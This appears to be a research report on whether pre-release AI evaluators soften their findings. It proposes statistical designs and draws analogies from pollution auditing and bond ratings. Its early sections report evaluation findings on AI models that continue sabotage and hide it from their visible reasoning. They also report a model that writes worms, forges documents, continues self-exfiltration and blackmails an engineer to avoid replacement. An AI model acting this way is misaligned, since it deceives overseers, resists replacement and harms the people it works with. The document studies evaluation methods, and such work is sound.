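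Access to a model's reasoning can have the same effect. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. AISI ran the models as research agents in 297 simulated scenarios and found no unprompted sabotage. It then gave them the record of a sabotage attempt already under way to see whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, 4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

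The more troubling result came from comparing the models' private reasoning with what they told the user. When the record included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match its output 65% of the time, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why. A later tester who saw only the outputs could have confirmed the 7% figure but would have had trouble finding the 65%, because sabotage disguised as benign work is hard to recognise without the reasoning. The finding is also a clear example of a government tester publishing bad news about an unreleased model while collaborating with its developer.

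Even within one study, testers may have deeper access to some models than to others. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) of AISI could read the full reasoning of three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, but not that of GPT-5. Anyone who pairs early and late findings from such a study has to record access separately for each model.

### The early version of Claude Opus 4

One of the harshest pre-release findings on record came from a test of an unfinished model. Anthropic had contracted Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in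 practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the system card when it released the finished model in May 2025.

By then the model had changed. While investigating why early snapshots were so willing to follow harmful instructions, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. System prompts are the top-level instructions a business gives a model before a conversation starts. Anthropic restored the data during training, but it didn't think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several other changes to its alignment training to control the problem. Early snapshots had almost always gone along with deceptive set-ups, such as a medical app that sold sham products, but the finished model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

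Some of the bad behaviour remained in the finished model. If the model was led to believe it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued, because Anthropic had added training against this only very late. In a scenario designed to leave it no other way to avoid replacement, it still tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs, even when its successor was said to share its values.

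Anthropic believed that Apollo's findings came largely, though not entirely, from the model's deference to harmful system prompts. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. Based on its own tests of similar scenarios, it thought the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models.

Apollo Research later tested Anthropic's belief in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), which compares the early and released versions on the same seven tasks, with Anthropic's permission. When the prompt gave the model no goal or simply stated one, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one. When the prompt told the model to achieve the goal and that nothing else mattered, the rate did not change significantly. Anthropic's belief was only partly right, since even the halved rate was higher than that of any of the smaller Sonnet models.

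This is close to an ideal matched pair for measuring the effect of a checkpoint, because the same organisation ran the same tests on both versions. With the plain prompts, the released model did better on five tasks and worse on one. A sign test on those six tasks gives a p-value of 0.22, which is not significant. Apollo found a significant difference by pooling all the attempts across tasks, which uses much more information, though attempts at the same task may not be fully independent. With the forceful prompts, the released model did better on four tasks and worse on three.

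A researcher who compared Apollo's original report with someone else's test of the public model would probably have found Apollo's report harsher. Much of the difference could come from training between the version Apollo tested and the public release, rather than from Apollo's independence. In a larger study, a few such pairs could also cancel out real softening in other pairs.

Apollo became less sure of its advice. It still didn't know whether the recommendation had been right or overly cautious, because it hadn't known how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards Anthropic planned, and it was hard to extrapolate from its toy scenarios. It proposed a more precise statement that recommended finding the source of the scheming and doing more safety training before any deployment. The new wording is milder, and Apollo still depended on developers for access when it wrote the statement.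 But Apollo gave its reasons in public and released the transcripts behind its most alarming examples, so readers can judge the change.

### When the unfinished version looks safer

Testing an early checkpoint can make the developer look worse or better, because later training can make a model better behaved but also more capable. After AISI published its first pre-release results for Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The older checkpoint had not completed the second attack, so a comparison of early and late findings that used its results would have understated the danger.

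Checkpoint mismatch therefore tends to make early findings overstate bad behaviour and understate capability. A study that pooled both kinds of finding could show no overall bias even if the mismatch affected every pair, because the two errors can offset each other. Testers often say how finished their version was. Apollo, for example, lists a "near-final" checkpoint for GPT-5.4 and a "representative final" one for GPT-5.5. A researcher could at least count such pairs separately from those that used an early snapshot.

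Testers sometimes deliberately limit what a model can do. For its cyber time horizons, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, because otherwise recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. AISI says this understates what the models can do. In its simulated network attacks, it gives models up to 100 million tokens. Comparing one of its capped results with another tester's uncapped result would show a difference in the developer's favour that came from the test setup.

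### Changes after release, and the appeal of bad news

The public version of a model can keep changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones tested at launch. If a developer has blocked known jailbreaks in the meantime, a later test will make the early findings look harsh. Updates that add skills will make them look lenient. Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to apply only to a defined version, with a new assessment after each update. Published scores can also change when the model doesn't. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the original tests.

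Early findings can also look better for the developer because the later tester exaggerated. Leicht argues that frightening results do well in the press and on social media, which puts pressure on evaluators to look for them. For findings about how a model tends to behave, he thinks a rate of 1% makes almost as good a headline as 50%. Pre-release testers face this pressure too. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) covered Apollo's findings on the early Opus 4 the day after the model's release. But no developer restrains an unaffiliated tester who wants attention, so the pressure probably pushes later findings further towards alarm than early ones.

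The table below lists these causes.

| Cause | Usual direction | Record needed to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher picks the harshest later result | Flattering | A dated rule for choosing, and a list of every later result that qualified |
| Unremarkable later results go unpublished | Flattering | A list of later tests started, with their outcomes |
| Troubling early results go unpublished | Flattering | A list of early tests started, and who decided against publishing |
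| Early tester highlights its most alarming exploratory result | Unflattering | The test plan, dated before testing began |
| Early tester gets a version without safeguards | Unflattering | The safeguards active in each test |
| Only the early tester can read the model's reasoning | Unflattering | What each tester could see, model by model |
| Early checkpoint, on a measure of behaviour | Usually unflattering | Checkpoint names, and the training done between them |
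| Early checkpoint, on a measure of capability | Usually flattering | Checkpoint names, and the training done between them |
| Early tester limits the model on purpose | Flattering | Token limits and scaffolds for both tests |
| Developer changes the public model | Either | The version and date of each test |
| Later tester gains from alarming news | Probably flattering | The later tester's full results and transcripts |

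## How can softening be told apart from shorter testing?

Softening and short testing both make early findings milder, so a count of flattering pairs can't separate them. A researcher needs a comparison in which the two explanations predict different results. The table lists six such comparisons, from weakest to strongest. Those marked "new" come from reasoning about the two explanations rather than from a published method.

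| Design | What softening predicts | What short testing predicts | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjust for effort | A lean towards the developer even at equal effort | No lean at equal effort | New, using a standard regression |
| Negative controls | Early scores are lower only on dangerous skills | Early scores are lower on harmless skills too | Epidemiology, adapted to AI testers |
| Rapid unaffiliated testers | Access-dependent testers lean further than the others | Both groups lean equally | New |
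| Same tester repeats its test | The repeat looks worse for the developer | The repeat matches the published result | New |
| Independent team works from the logs | The logs or a rerun show more danger than the report | All three agree | New, building on guidance about record-keeping |
| Random assignment | Findings are milder when the developer can end access | Findings are milder when the window is short | Experiments on auditors in other fields, adapted |

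### Adjusting for effort

This design is the cheapest because it uses results that already exist. The researcher fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the discordant pairs:

log(F / (1 − F)) = a + b × log(later effort / earlier effort)

Here *F* is the chance that a discordant pair favours the developer. When the two testers put in equal effort, the last term is zero and only *a* remains. If shorter testing explains all of the lean towards the developer, *a* should be close to zero, which means discordant pairs split evenly at equal effort. If testers soften their findings, *a* should be positive.

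The logarithm follows from the simple model of effort and discovery. When a flaw is rare and the later tester makes k times as many attempts, the model predicts about k flattering pairs for every unflattering one, which matches the equation with a = 0 and b = 1. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also supports using a logarithm. Across seven models and two simulated attacks, performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used during the test, with no sign of levelling off.

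If early testers hide half of the rare flaws they find, the odds that a discordant pair favours the developer double at every effort ratio. At equal effort, two thirds of discordant pairs would then favour the developer. Halving the number of early attempts would change the overall count by the same amount, so the researcher has to know how much effort each tester made to tell the two apart.

Inaccurate records of testing effort can make honest testers appear to soften their findings. Suppose every tester is honest, later testers typically make four times as many attempts, and half of the variation in the recorded effort ratios is error because the researcher guessed the hours from publication dates. The fitted line will be about half as steep as it should be and will predict that, at equal effort, about two thirds of pairs favour the developer, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that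 testers hide half of what they find.

The estimate is very uncertain when few pairs have near-equal effort. Suppose there were 100 discordant pairs, and the later tester usually made between 3 and 20 times as many attempts. Estimating the result at equal effort would then mean extending the line beyond nearly all the data. With honest testers, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 10% to 90% flattering.

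Effort can also have abrupt effects that a smooth curve misses. The Last Ones is a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 5 million to 25 million tokens would not have changed whether a model finished, but raising it from 25 million to 35 million might have. The researcher should therefore record the budget per attempt separately from the number of attempts.

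Even with perfect effort records, *a* would include the effects of every other difference between early and late tests, such as the use of an unfinished checkpoint in early tests. A positive *a* is a reason to try one of the stronger designs.

### Harmless skills as negative controls

A rushed tester should underestimate a model's harmless skills as well as its dangerous ones, but a tester who softens findings to protect the developer has no reason to understate how well the model fixes ordinary software. Harmless skills can therefore serve as negative controls. Softening should not affect their results, so any difference between pre-release and post-release results for these skills should have another cause, such as shorter testing.

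*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for using negative controls to detect bias. The suspected cause must not affect the control, and the control must share the sources of bias that affect the main comparison. In AI testing, a wish to please the developer must therefore not change the score on harmless tasks, and a shortage of time must lower that score about as much as it lowers the score on dangerous tasks.

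The researcher should record whether the early score was lower rather than whether it flattered the developer, because a low score on a harmless skill usually makes the developer look worse. Suppose 12 models each have an early and a late score on a hacking test and on a harmless software test. The early scores average 9 points lower on hacking and 7 points lower on software. If short testing accounts for the 7-point software gap and lowers hacking scores equally, only the remaining 2 points could be softening. If that remainder varies between models with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of its average is 8/√12, or about 2.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Had the software gap been 1 point, the remainder would have been 8 points, and short testing would have been a poor explanation for the hacking gap.

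Scores on harmless tasks depend on testing effort. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that when AISI raised models' token budgets, success on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens, and success on mathematical and academic questions rose by around 22%. But about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with more than ten million tokens, and some needed 50 million.

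The comparison is most likely to fail if the harmless task is much shorter than the dangerous one. A tester can run a science quiz in an afternoon, so a ten-day window barely affects the score, but the same window could be too short for a long simulated attack. Pre-release scores would then be lower only on the dangerous test, which is the same pattern softening would produce, even though the tester was honest. The harmless task should therefore take about as long as the dangerous one and use the same scaffold and budget. Setting up and repairing a large computer network might be a fair match for attacking one. Few pre-release testers now have a reason to run such tasks, so they would have to add them specially for this comparison.

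A tester who wants to please the developer might also inflate the harmless scores, because high scores help sell the model. That would break the other condition. The gap between dangerous and harmless scores would still be evidence of bias, but the harmless scores would no longer show how much the tester's haste affected the results.

Two biases can also cancel out in the control. If short testing lowers the early software score by 5 points and a faulty hosting service lowers the later one by 5 points, the control shows no gap. The researcher might then blame softening for a gap in hacking scores that short testing caused. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that such controls may both raise false alarms and miss real problems.

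Researchers often skip the reasoning that would expose such weaknesses. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of those papers, 43.5% didn't name the type of bias they were trying to address, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it. Bots and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance what counts as a null result and which direction they expect the bias to take. Researchers studying AI testers might decide, for example, that any harmless gap under 2 points counts as no gap, provided they have enough models to detect one that small.

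With dozens of harmless measures as controls, a researcher could also recalibrate the p-values. The researcher would use the controls to estimate the centre and spread of differences that arise without softening, rather than assume they centre on zero, and then compare the differences on the dangerous tests with that distribution. The original version of this method used 37 controls in one example and 67 in another. It lowers the risk of a false alarm but makes real effects harder to detect.

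### Comparing with testers who hurry but need no favours

Like pre-release testers, unaffiliated testers who publish within days of release are short of time, but they have no access to lose. If both groups' early findings favour the developer to the same degree when compared with later results, short testing time is probably enough to explain it.

Suppose a study has 40 discordant pairs in which an access-dependent tester produced the early result, and 30 of them favour the developer. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.002. In another 40 discordant pairs, a rapid unaffiliated tester produced the early result, and 27 favour the developer, which is also significant (p = 0.038).

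The shares, 75% and 67.5%, each look striking alone, but they differ by only 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to +27. If the underlying shares were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 62% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.62). The data are consistent with honest testing done in a hurry, but they don't rule out a good deal of softening. Detecting a true difference of 7.5 points with 80% power would require about 570 discordant pairs in each group. Detecting a difference between 75% and 50% would require about 58, and more if the pairs come in clusters.

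The comparison assumes that the two groups are equally rushed and test under similar conditions, which is often untrue. Rapid testers have to use the public product with its safeguards, and they may run into hosting faults in launch week. Both make their early results milder. Pre-release testers may instead have a helpful-only model. Both groups' early findings could then favour the developer equally, even if the access-dependent testers had softened theirs. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the groups on safeguards and testing effort and using the same later tester for both.

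It is hard to decide which testers count as unaffiliated. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The scale runs from self-review, through outside organisations paid by the company they audit, to auditors with enforceable access rights whom another party appoints and pays. An unpaid tester whose access can be revoked, such as METR, doesn't fit clearly anywhere on this scale.

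In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask whether an evaluator can carry out adversarial tests without risking its access, which is a better question for this purpose. They say an evaluator has full control of its resources only if a provider can't withdraw those resources at its discretion, and they count free credits from a provider as partial control. By that rule, an academic team that runs on a developer's credits shouldn't be in the unaffiliated group.

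Some rapid testers may also hope a developer will invite them to test its next model early. If they soften their findings for that reason, the two groups' findings will look more alike and the study will underestimate softening.

Launch-week results from these rapid tests can also be paired with pre-release results on the same model that took roughly equal effort to obtain, and the regression lacks such pairs.

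### The same tester repeats its own test

As a more direct check, the pre-release tester can rerun its test on the public model with the original prompts, scaffold, number of attempts and token budget. It can then test for longer and report that result separately.

Suppose the tester reported a 20% success rate before release, and someone else later reported 35%. If the tester repeats the test and gets 21% with the original budget and 34% with a larger one, the difference in effort explains nearly the whole gap. If the repeat gives 33% with the original budget, effort explains little of the gap, and the tester should explain why the first result was so much lower.

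The main assumption is that the tester reports the repeat honestly, but the tester may still depend on the developer, and a result that contradicts its earlier report would embarrass it. The tester also knows what worked the first time and may get more out of the same budget, so it should reuse the original settings before trying any improvements. The comparison also needs the same checkpoint, so the developer would have to confirm that the two versions are the same or give the tester the old one again.

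METR has measured released models more than once, but not in this way. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post, reports that METR's January update raised Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR had changed both the tasks and the testing software, so this 11% rise doesn't show whether its original report was mild.

The scoring method must also stay the same. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a staff member explains that correcting a mistake in the statistical model lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. If METR had scored an early test before that correction and a repeat after it, the model would have appeared to get weaker, and the change could have hidden a real softening of the same size. The tester should save its scoring code and use it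 for both runs.

### An independent team works from the logs

If an independent team gets the original logs, it can check the early result without relying on the tester's honesty. It can start by rescoring the transcripts, which doesn't require running the model. If the tester ran out of time, the logs will contain no successful attack. If the logs contain a success that the report omits, short testing can't explain the omission, although a scoring mistake might.

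The team can then rerun the same protocol on the public model. However, a tester could soften its findings by deliberately using a weak scaffold, and then the logs, the report and the rerun would all agree. The team should therefore also read the record of settings that the tester tried and discarded. A tester who found a much better scaffold on the second day but reported results from a worse one would need a good reason.

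Guidance on keeping such records already exists. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they dropped and why. They should also keep full logs of each run, with the model version, the hosting provider and an identifier for the exact version of the code, and tag the run as debugging, development or final. The guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards and leaves some problems with testing agents to other documents, so testers of dangerous capabilities would have to extend it.

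Public records leave out details that outsiders need to repeat a test. In the database that Reuel and colleagues built, no result from an agent benchmark includes the evaluation plan or the limits on the run, such as how long the agent could work. Testers may keep these details privately.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks before release, keeps a set of private tasks that it doesn't share with any outside body, so that developers can't train on them. An independent team couldn't rerun those tasks unless SecureBio made an exception, but it could ask SecureBio to run them while an observer watched.

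A rerun can also differ from the original by chance. A model's answers vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that should make them most repeatable. If the first test had 4 successes in 10 attempts and the rerun has 7, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, so the difference is only weak evidence of a real change.

Teams with thousands of transcripts will want an AI model to help score them, but that model shouldn't come from the developer of the model under test. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that an auditor built on the same model as the system it audits is likely to share that system's blind spots, and that AI judges give higher scores to text that resembles their own output.

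### Random assignment

Most of the designs so far compare testers who differ in ways the researcher may not know about. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide which tester gets which model or which terms. Economists have run such an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

Randomly assigning testers to models would stop developers from choosing agreeable ones, but it wouldn't remove the testers' need for future access. To measure the effect of that need, the experiment has to vary the terms. In half of the tests, the tester's access to the developer's next model would be guaranteed whatever it reports. In the other half, the developer would decide, as it usually does now. A separate coin toss would give each tester either 10 or 30 days. The outcome could be the gap between the early score and a later benchmark score, in points:

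| | 10 days | 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer decides on future access | 12 | 7 |
| Future access guaranteed | 9 | 4 |

In these invented results, 20 more days of testing reduce the gap by 5 points and guaranteed access reduces it by 3. The experiment estimates each effect separately, and more cleanly than any other design.

Charnock and colleagues list other terms that developers and evaluators must settle, and an experiment could vary many of them. Assessments can have a fixed or flexible length, and they can take place at the developer's discretion, after particular events, or unannounced. The public may get anything from no information to a detailed report. An experimenter could also send half the drafts to the developer for a confidentiality check and the other half to a neutral reviewer.

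The biggest problem is sample size. If the gap varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an experiment with 40 independent tests would have a standard error of about 3.2 points for each effect, too large to detect a 3-point effect. Detecting it with 80% power would require about 350 tests, more than twice the total number of outside evaluations cited in the 75 system cards described earlier.

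Guaranteeing a tester access to a developer's next model may not remove the tester's incentive to soften its findings. The tester still needs access from other companies, which may read its report, and it might doubt that the developer will keep the promise. Either problem would make the experiment underestimate softening. Testers who know they are in a study of softening may also be stricter than usual, which would hide the effect. Developers also have to agree to take part, and the ones that refuse may be the ones their testers fear most.

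### Checking the wording against the data

A tester can report accurate numbers but describe them too favourably. Blinded readers can check for this without a later result by judging whether a report's conclusions match its own data.

In one version, the researcher splits each report into data and conclusions and removes any mention of access and the names of the tester, developer and model. Some readers see only the data and rate how worrying they are on a five-point scale. Others see only the conclusions and rate how worried an ordinary reader would be by them. If the conclusions of access-dependent reports are regularly milder than their data, and those of unaffiliated reports aren't, that is evidence of softening. A tester with too little time should have thin data and say so, so the two ratings would still match.

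METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would make a good test case, since it called OpenAI's detection of the model's faults "a reassuring sign". Readers who saw the faults without METR's argument might rate them as alarming, so the data half should include any reasoning a tester relies on, but not the conclusion drawn from it.

Medical researchers have done a lot of this work under the name "spin". *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on it. Several had used a scale that rates spin as high when a trial's main result is non-significant but its authors, for instance, express no uncertainty or recommend the treatment anyway. On average, 30% of abstracts and 22% of main texts reached that level. Comparing the abstract with the main text can also reveal softening. In one sample of 43 wound-care trials, 74% gave at least one non-significant result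 in the main text, but only 28% did so in the abstract. For AI, the obvious equivalent is to compare a tester's full report with the summary in the developer's system card.

The method can detect a difference between conflicted and independent authors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined six papers and found that conclusions agreed with results 17% less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found five reviews of artificially sweetened drinks that had unfavourable results but favourable conclusions. All five had authors with financial conflicts of interest, although industry had sponsored none of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that authors can describe their work too favourably even when they aren't paid directly for it. Chiu and colleagues found the overall link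 between spin and funding inconclusive, perhaps because the studies differed so much.

Most of this research uses unblinded readers, a weakness that an AI study should avoid. In one review, 34 reports assessed published articles. Of these, 27 used more than one independent reader, but only 2 hid the author, funder or journal from them. Readers who expect company-funded authors to exaggerate may see exaggeration where there is none. *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, an editorial on one well-known study of drug-company funding, lists unblinded review among that study's possible sources of bias.

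Blind reading can't detect that a tester left out a damaging result, because the remaining data and the conclusions will match. A tester may also base its judgement on confidential information, as METR did when it relied on scores and answers from Anthropic. Reasonable conclusions could then look too mild or too harsh to readers who can't see that information.

Testers could prevent much of this softening by settling the wording before they know the results. In *Ambulatory Care vs Overnight Hospitalization After Anterior Surgery for Cervical Radiculopathy*, a trial of neck surgery, the writing committee first agreed on how to interpret the possible outcomes. It then saw the results with the groups labelled A and B, and agreed on a written interpretation before learning which group was which. An AI tester could similarly decide in advance that a success rate below 10% means "limited" help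 to an attacker and one above 40% means "substantial" help. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats preregistration as best practice, including approval of draft results reports before work on the model begins.

### A protocol for a registered study

A credible study would combine several of these designs and commit to its methods before the results exist. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers who use language models register their full analysis and a rule for which future models qualify, then run the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. When they tried this, six of the seven analysis settings that had produced a false effect on the previous model failed to produce it on the new one. A study of testers has a different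 subject, but it could use the same rule to prevent researchers from choosing models whose results are convenient, since the models wouldn't exist yet.

The study could run like this.

1. Register the developers, types of test and models that qualify, in enough detail for a stranger to decide whether a new release counts. Thomas and colleagues also recommend saying what happens when a new model family appears or a model fails basic checks.
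2. Enrol every qualifying pre-release test before it starts, so that mild, alarming and inconclusive results all enter the study.
3. Have each tester lodge its logs and complete first draft with a neutral body before the developer sees the draft.
4. After release, have the tester repeat its test at the original budget, and then with more time. An independent team reruns a random sample of the tests.
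5. Recruit unaffiliated testers to run the same measures in the first week after release, along with some harmless tasks of similar length.
6. Give the reports to blind readers, using the directions and tie thresholds that the team fixed at registration.
7. Compare the flattering share between access-dependent and unaffiliated testers as the main analysis, with whole models or testers as clusters. State in advance how large a difference would matter and how many pairs the study needs to detect it.
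8. Publish everything that the confidentiality terms allow, including any departures from the plan.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, shows that such discipline is practical. Its team registered the inclusion rules, the treatment of missing values and a check by two human coders, and the paper lists its deviations from that plan. Registration is still rare for the tests themselves. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a registered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

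The study would also need records that testers seldom publish:

| Record | What it should contain | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours | Each person's working time, divided between setup, testing and review | Comparing effort without guessing from dates |
| Tokens and attempts | The budget and use for every run, including failed and debugging runs | Separating longer attempts from more numerous ones |
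| Checkpoint | The exact version, the safeguards in force and the developer's statement of what changed before release | Ruling out a change in the model |
| Settings | Every prompt and scaffold tried, with the code version and the reason for dropping it | Repeating the test and spotting a deliberately weak one |
| Developer edits | Each draft, with the date, the requested change and who asked for it | Finding out who made a conclusion milder |
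| Terms of access | Payment, approval rights, promises about future models and pending job offers | Classifying the tester as access-dependent or unaffiliated |

The edit record can show at what stage a report became milder than the test logs. If the first draft matches the logs and the published version is milder, the change came during the developer's review. If the first draft is already milder than the logs, the tester softened the finding without being asked or made an honest mistake. SecureBio already lets developers see its reports early to point out confidential information, but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. A study could compare drafts to check whether such a promise was kept.

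## What have paired comparisons in other fields shown?

Researchers in several other fields have compared the findings of people who had a reason to please somebody with those of people who didn't. The clearest case is pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where an independent team could measure the same chimney again.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit from an auditor that the factory chooses and pays. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test how accurate these audits were and whether different terms for auditors would improve them.

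The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly chose about half of them for new terms. These plants had to use an auditor that the researchers picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings with the same methods at the same spot. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to these repeats, which the researchers called backchecks.

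The other plants kept the old terms. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors or giving the regulator the results.

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of backchecks were over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of backchecks. Auditors had apparently invented many of the numbers and picked ones that would attract little attention. They also overstated the dust from some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing an ordinary reading was easier than documenting an unusually low one.

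Across all the pollutants, the estimates were roughly as follows:

| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Backchecks within the limit | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old terms | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New terms | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new terms got rid of about four fifths of the false reports of compliance.

Auditors can record cleaner air than backcheckers even when they report honestly. They booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly that day, whereas the backcheckers turned up unannounced. But plants on the new terms also knew when the auditor was coming, so advance notice can't explain why the gap between audits and backchecks was so much smaller for them.

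Random selection made the two groups of plants similar on average, and the backchecks allowed for any difference in how much they really polluted. Six months after the last audits, pollution from the plants on the new terms was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that from the other plants. A comparison of the auditors' reports alone would therefore have underestimated how much the auditors had changed.

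To check whether better auditors had taken the new work, the researchers looked at firms that worked on both sets of terms at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants on the new terms, so its findings differed depending on who had hired it. A stricter comparison, which subtracted the backcheck from each reading, pointed the same way but used far fewer readings and wasn't significant (p = 0.12).

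The experiment has a weakness as evidence about AI testers because it can't separate the effect of better incentives from the effect of more resources. Plants on the old terms paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The researchers introduced a new fee that covered the cost of the work together with the changes that improved auditors' incentives.

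Duflo and colleagues doubt that money alone would have helped. They estimated that taking the samples cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees, while the new terms paid only 21,000 more, so an unchecked auditor would have made more money by skipping the samples and keeping the raise. Reported pollution also jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. A lack of money can explain why an auditor took no sample, but not why the auditor then wrote down a number just under the limit.

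### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A bond rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors used to pay for these ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers.

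*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers, but rose after S&P began charging them too, until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. In an earlier summary of the work, which covered corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, enough to cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

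The method is called difference-in-differences. The estimated effect of the switch is

(S&P after − Moody's after) − (S&P before − Moody's before).

Suppose one rating category is worth one point. S&P's average rises from 6.8 before the switch to 7.5 afterwards, and Moody's rises from 7.0 to 7.5 without any change in who paid. So 0.5 points of S&P's 0.7-point rise probably came from something that affected both agencies, such as a stronger economy. That leaves 0.2 points for the switch.

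This calculation assumes that the gap between the agencies would have stayed the same if S&P hadn't changed its fees, but a change in regulation makes that less certain. In June 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote ratings from a few approved agencies into its financial rules, which guaranteed those agencies a market. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) found that companies Moody's rated after the new rules were more likely to default than companies it had given the same rating before. So Moody's, the benchmark, seems to have become more lenient partway through the period.

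If the rules made both agencies more lenient by the same amount, the subtraction removes their effect. If they affected S&P more, the estimated effect of the switch in fees wrongly includes the excess. Behr and colleagues studied only Moody's ratings, so their results don't show which happened.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. This is the best evidence against a general loosening of standards, which would probably have raised the other ratings too. It isn't conclusive, because Behr and colleagues found that Moody's ratings declined in quality mainly for small companies, whose bonds may often be the riskier ones.

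The comparison also can't show which agency was right. S&P may have been too strict before 1974, and it may have learned more about issuers once they became its clients. Checking the ratings against later defaults, as Behr and colleagues did for Moody's, would help settle that.

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that bad ratings can also come from a lack of skill. Between July 2007 and June 2009, there were almost no new bonds backed by subprime mortgages, so S&P had no fees to win by giving their issuers generous ratings. Yet it kept many ratings on existing bonds far too high. In April 2008, UBS analysts expected 292 of the 400 bonds in a set of market indices to lose at least some principal, but S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade. More bonds eventually defaulted than UBS had predicted.

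Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts had become bad at judging credit after decades of not needing to be good at it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since S&P may have had other reasons to avoid downgrades, such as reluctance to admit earlier mistakes. But the case suggests that removing a conflict of interest won't make a rater competent. An AI tester with guaranteed access but a poor scaffold would still miss dangerous abilities.

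### Drug trials and their sponsors

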